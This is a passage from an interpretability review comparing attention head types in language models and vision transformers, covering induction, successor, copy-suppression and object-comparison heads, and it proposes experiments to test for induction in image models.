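| Duplicate-token heads and heads for phrases that refer to the same thing | Heads that group similar patches | Loosely similar | Probably different | Not tested in vision | Weak |
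| Heads that attend to the item that doesn't fit | Face and key-point heads in DINO | Known only for the language head | Unknown | Not tested | Weak |
| Localization heads in multimodal models | None in a pure image model | Needs word tokens | Not applicable | Not applicable | No match possible |

The two best-supported rules for attending, to a sink and to neighbouring tokens, may have different origins. A sink can help any model with a standard softmax, whatever its training data, but attending to neighbours helps only if neighbouring tokens are related. Training one small transformer on ordinary images and an identical one on images whose patches are shuffled into the same random order every time would test this. Sinks should form in both models. In the model trained on shuffled images, either offset heads should not form, or each patch should learn to attend to its original neighbour's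 new position, which would no longer be in a fixed direction.

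## Head types found in only one modality

Offset heads and sink heads have close counterparts in language models, but several well-studied language heads have no known counterpart in vision transformers, and some vision heads have none in language models. A type may be known in only one kind of model because it isn't useful in the other, or because researchers haven't run the test that would find it there.

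### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains A followed by B, and A occurs again later, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. For example, after "Mrs Lee said Mrs", it makes "Lee" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) traces this behaviour to two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it, and the induction head in a later layer uses that information to find what followed the earlier A.

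| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | Nothing, because no token comes before it |
| 2 | Lee | "The token before me is Mrs" |
| 3 | said | "The token before me is Lee" |
| 4 | Mrs | "The token before me is said" |

The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at position 4 comes from the word "Mrs", and its keys come from the information in the last column. Only position 2 follows an earlier "Mrs", so the head attends there, copies "Lee" and raises the probability that "Lee" comes next. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), one layer isn't enough because "Lee" and the second "Mrs" initially share no information, so a query from one can't match a key from the other.

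To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Because the tokens are random, grammar and word frequency can't help predict them. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that came right after the current token's earlier appearance and also raises that token's score in the model's output.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 language models through training. Induction heads formed early, at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, which the paper defines as how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

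Models seem to form induction heads because copying helps them predict text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave language models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in copying component. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary ones but had four induction heads instead of 13–15. So a model can lack a head type because another component already does the same job.

Induction doesn't require an exact repeat. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One such head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because both words end a line and share a vowel sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words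 instead of single tokens. With the token-level induction heads removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. An image counterpart to induction heads would probably need loose matching too.

### Successor, copy-suppression and syntactic heads

Successor heads turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. *Successor Heads* tests for them by passing a token through a head's output matrix and checking whether the next item scores higher than every other item in the sequence. A successor head passes this test for more than half the tokens in a set that includes numbers, days, months and letters. The test depends on a head's output, so attention maps alone wouldn't reveal the type.

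Copy-suppression heads stop a language model from repeating a word too readily. After "All's fair in love and", the model's early layers may predict "love" because it has just occurred. A copy-suppression head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one such head in GPT-2 Small. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

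Their work also helps explain why removing a head can seem harmless. In a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, they removed the three main heads that copy the name. Two copy-suppression heads then had less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

Syntactic heads link grammatically related words. Besides the head for direct objects, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that link nouns to their determiners (words such as "the") and prepositions to their objects. A head that finds one relation well may not be the only one encoding it. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, mentions a hypothesis that several heads together encode relations such as the one between a verb and its object, although the evidence is only qualitative.

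These types depend on things that many image models lack. A model that only classifies photographs doesn't predict individual patches, so it has no copied prediction to suppress. Patches also have no fixed order like the days of the week, and no grammar that linguists have annotated.

### Looking for induction in image models

No published experiment appears to have tested for induction heads in vision transformers, for example with repeated random patches, or in image models that predict patches one after another. Researchers have found one component that the mechanism could use, the offset heads.

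Vision transformers may contain "composition circuits" that resemble induction circuits, but this proposal is untested. An attention head in an early layer would collect information from the patches around a given patch. A later attention head would then combine that information in the central patch, so that a green patch, a diagonal line and a curved edge could together be represented as a grasshopper's head. The proposal is based on the observation that early layers attend to nearby patches and late layers attend more widely, but this would also be true of a model without these circuits.

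The proposed circuit lacks the main feature of induction, which is finding an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. It is also unclear what the later head would add, because a head that attends to the neighbours already writes their information to the central patch, where the small network after the attention block can combine it. To test the proposal, researchers would first have to identify a later head that depends on the early one, then remove each and see whether recognition of small parts gets worse.

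Models that generate images in sequence are a more natural place to look for single-modality head types. Janus-Pro generates an image as a 24×24 grid of 576 tokens, row by row, predicting each token from the text prompt and all earlier tokens. *SSD* (2025), a method for making such models more efficient, divides their heads into spatial and semantic types. In some heads, attention spikes at regular intervals, at the tokens in the grid's margin columns.

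*Understand Before You Generate* (2025) mapped the attention of LlamaGen, another model of this kind. The largest weights fell on the token for the class label or text prompt and on tokens next to the current one in the image. The attention to neighbours resembles that of offset heads, and the token directly above is a whole row earlier in the sequence. These maps don't rule out induction heads, which would attend strongly to a distant token only if the picture contained a pattern to continue.

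### Completing a pattern from an example

Some image models can continue a pattern from an example in the picture. In *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting*, Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues (2022) arranged pictures in a 2×2 grid. The top row showed a photograph and its correct result, such as an outline of the object, and the bottom row showed a new photograph and an empty cell for the model to fill.

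They trained four types of model on ImageNet photographs or on 88,645 figures from computer vision papers, many of which place images and results side by side. The table shows the overlap with the correct outline, out of 100, averaged over four sets of images. Copying the example's outline into the empty cell scores 14.9.

| Model | What it predicts | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on figures |
|---|---|---|---|
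| VQGAN | Image codes in sequence, line by line | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| BEiT | Codes for hidden patches | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| MAE | Pixels of hidden patches | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| MAE-VQGAN | Codes for hidden patches | 5.3 | 27.2 |

All four models improved when they learned from figures, and none trained on ImageNet did as well as simple copying. This is good evidence that training data affects whether an image model learns to use examples. The best model fills in hidden patches with two-way attention, so predicting in sequence wasn't necessary. Bar and colleagues didn't examine individual heads, so the results don't show whether any model used induction. VQGAN would be a good candidate for testing this, because after training on figures it scored the same as copying the example. That could be a coincidence, or the model could largely be repeating what it has seen.

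In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the heads of MAE-VQGAN. For each head and token, they compared how much the output varied between tasks, such as outlining objects or adding colour, with how much it varied within a task. The outputs of some heads clustered clearly by task. They then gave the model a new photograph without an example and replaced selected head outputs with their averages for the desired task. The model did the task better than it had with an example, using 22.5% less computation.

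This image result resembles the discovery of "function vector" heads in language models, which are heads whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats function vector heads and induction heads as two separate explanations of in-context learning. The image result therefore supports a counterpart to function vector heads, but it isn't evidence for induction heads.

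Hojel and colleagues also had to change the method used on language models, which searched for task information at the last token of the prompt. MAE-VQGAN doesn't process an image in sequence, so it has no obvious equivalent of the last token, and they had to search over many positions and heads together.

### Heads that compare objects

Induction requires a model to relate distant tokens by what they contain. Vision transformers can learn to do something similar with objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to judge whether two objects have the same shape and colour. In a harder task, the models had to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, the answer is "same" if the objects differ within each pair. CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

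The researchers classified heads by the share of an object's attention that goes outside the object, excluding the class token. By this definition, a local head attends within the object, whatever the object's size. In the CLIP ViT-B/16, attention within objects dominated the first six layers and peaked in layer 3. Attention to the other object peaked in layer 6 on the two-object task and in layer 5 on the four-object task, where attention between the two pairs peaked later. In later layers, nearly all attention from the objects went to the background, possibly because the model was using background patches as registers.

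So the model appears to represent each object first and then compare them. Two experiments support this, in addition to the attention maps. In the four-object task, Lepori and colleagues found one direction in the token vectors for "same" and another for "different". Adding the opposite direction to a pair's tokens in layer 5 reliably changed the model's judgement of that pair, while adding the direction that already matched the pair had little effect.

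Training models from scratch with an additional loss that rewards this order of attention raised test accuracy on the two-object task from 76.5% to 93.9%. On the four-object task, this loss alone left accuracy at chance, but adding a second loss that separates shape from colour raised accuracy to 94.1%.

Comparison heads are only loosely similar to induction heads. Lepori and colleagues averaged their attention scores over pictures with matching and non-matching objects, so the scores don't show whether a head attends more when the objects match. They leave identifying the exact heads to future work. DINOv2 and supervised models showed the same stages, but a DINO model on the four-object task didn't. The models had also been fine-tuned to compare objects, and such heads may be of little use in a vision transformer that only classifies photographs.

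### Heads known mainly from image models

Row and column heads depend on the two-dimensional layout of images. Yeh and colleagues compare this kind of attention to a long, thin filter, whereas convolutional networks usually use square ones. Text is a single sequence, but line breaks give it a layout too. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a partial analogue because it attends from one line break to an earlier one. A closer match would attend to the same column in the line above, which could be useful for tables and computer code. The published catalogues don't seem to test for such a head.

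Figure and background heads depend on solid objects covering many neighbouring patches. The closest thing in text is a long word that the model splits into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues describe concept-level heads that attend to the ends of multi-token words. These heads and the line-width head group tokens into units, but they don't separate the main subject of a text from everything else. Researchers could look for text heads that do by marking the tokens that name a passage's main subject and computing the score that He and colleagues use for objects and background, but nobody appears to have done so.

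Colour and brightness heads depend on properties that vary continuously, such as the shade of red in a patch, whereas two words are either the same token or not. Numbers are an exception because they lie on a scale. Gould and colleagues found that language models represent positions in different sequences in a shared way, so the representations of "February" and "2" have something in common. However, successor heads use this information to determine what they write, whereas an analogue of a brightness head would attend according to closeness on the scale, for example more from 70 to 68 than from 70 to 12. Researchers don't seem to have tested for this either.

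Yeh and colleagues could have found such an analogue in language models, because they used the same tool on BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. But they designed artificial images for the vision model and mostly used existing text datasets for the language models. Testing the language models on lists of gradually changing numbers would have been a fairer comparison. Their failure to find an analogue is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

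### Four possible causes

**Direction of attention.** GPT-style models can attend only to earlier tokens, while vision transformers usually have two-way attention. This difference doesn't explain the lack of known induction heads in vision. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small language models with the same architecture, some using one-way attention to predict the next token and others using two-way attention to predict hidden tokens.

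Both groups learned induction, but only with at least two layers. The two-way models could copy from a later occurrence almost as well as from an earlier one. In these models, previous-token and next-token heads gathered information about the hidden token's neighbours, and heads in the next layer used it to find a matching place. In the two-layer models, removing either the main previous-token head or the main next-token head lowered the induction score by 46–64%.

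Two-way attention changed how induction works. In a GPT-style model, the current word is visible and can supply the query. In a two-way model, every hidden token starts as the same placeholder, so the query has to come from its neighbours. When the two-way models could see only the neighbours on the left, they did worse than the one-way models. They did better when they could see both sides.

Training a vision transformer to classify images doesn't directly reward it for continuing a repeated pattern, which is what induction heads do. Training it to predict hidden patches does, at least when patterns repeat, as in a brick wall or a striped shirt. BEiT and MAE are trained this way, so they are better places to look for induction heads than a supervised vision transformer. MAE's encoder never receives the hidden patches, so within MAE the decoder that reconstructs them is the better place to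 look.

**Data.** Text consists of a fixed set of tokens that often recur exactly, while patches vary continuously, but induction heads can form on continuous inputs too. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a small transformer trained on sequences of random continuous vectors developed previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second. How often the training data contains a pattern worth copying may matter more than whether the inputs are discrete. Bar and colleagues found that models used examples much better after training on figures with repeated layouts, which fits this idea, although they didn't look for induction heads.

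**Research methods.** Researchers found many of the head types in language models by designing prompts for a narrow task, such as repeated random tokens or a sentence with two names. They have done this less often with images, though Lepori and colleagues did it with pairs of objects. A language model's vocabulary also makes a head's output easy to read, and the tests for successor heads, copy suppression and the copying part of induction all rely on this vocabulary. Supervised vision models and DINO have no vocabulary for individual patches, but BEiT and LlamaGen predict codes from a fixed set, so similar tests should work on them.

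These causes can act together. A copying head may form only if the training objective rewards copying and the data contain something to copy, and researchers would still miss the head without a suitable test.

### Which models to compare

The table shows how five models differ on the first three causes.

| Model | Data | Attention | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text | One-way | Next token |
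| BERT | Text | Two-way | Hidden tokens |
| LlamaGen | Images | One-way | Next image token |
| BEiT | Images | Two-way | Hidden patches |
| Supervised vision transformer | Images | Two-way | Label of the whole image |

GPT-2 differs from a supervised vision transformer in its data, attention direction and training objective, so any of these could explain a head type found in only one of the two models. BERT is a fairer comparison because it also has two-way attention. BERT and BEiT are closer still because both learn by predicting hidden parts of the input. If a head type occurs in BERT but not in BEiT, the difference between text and images is the most likely explanation, provided that researchers used equivalent tests.

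Testing LlamaGen would help to separate the possible causes, because it has one-way attention and predicts the next token, as GPT-2 does, but works with images. If it has induction heads and BEiT doesn't, image data doesn't prevent them. If neither has them, the data becomes a more likely cause. The existing models also differ in size, training time and how they divide their input, so a cleaner experiment would repeat Catruna and Radoi's design with images. Researchers would train one-way and two-way models of the same size on the same image codes, with and without many repeated patterns, and test them all for induction.

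If the right half of every test picture repeats the left half, the matching patch is always seven columns away on a 14×14 grid, so an offset head with that fixed distance would look like an induction head. Placing the copy at a different distance and direction in each picture would avoid this, because only a head that recognises the repeated surroundings could keep attending to the correct patch.
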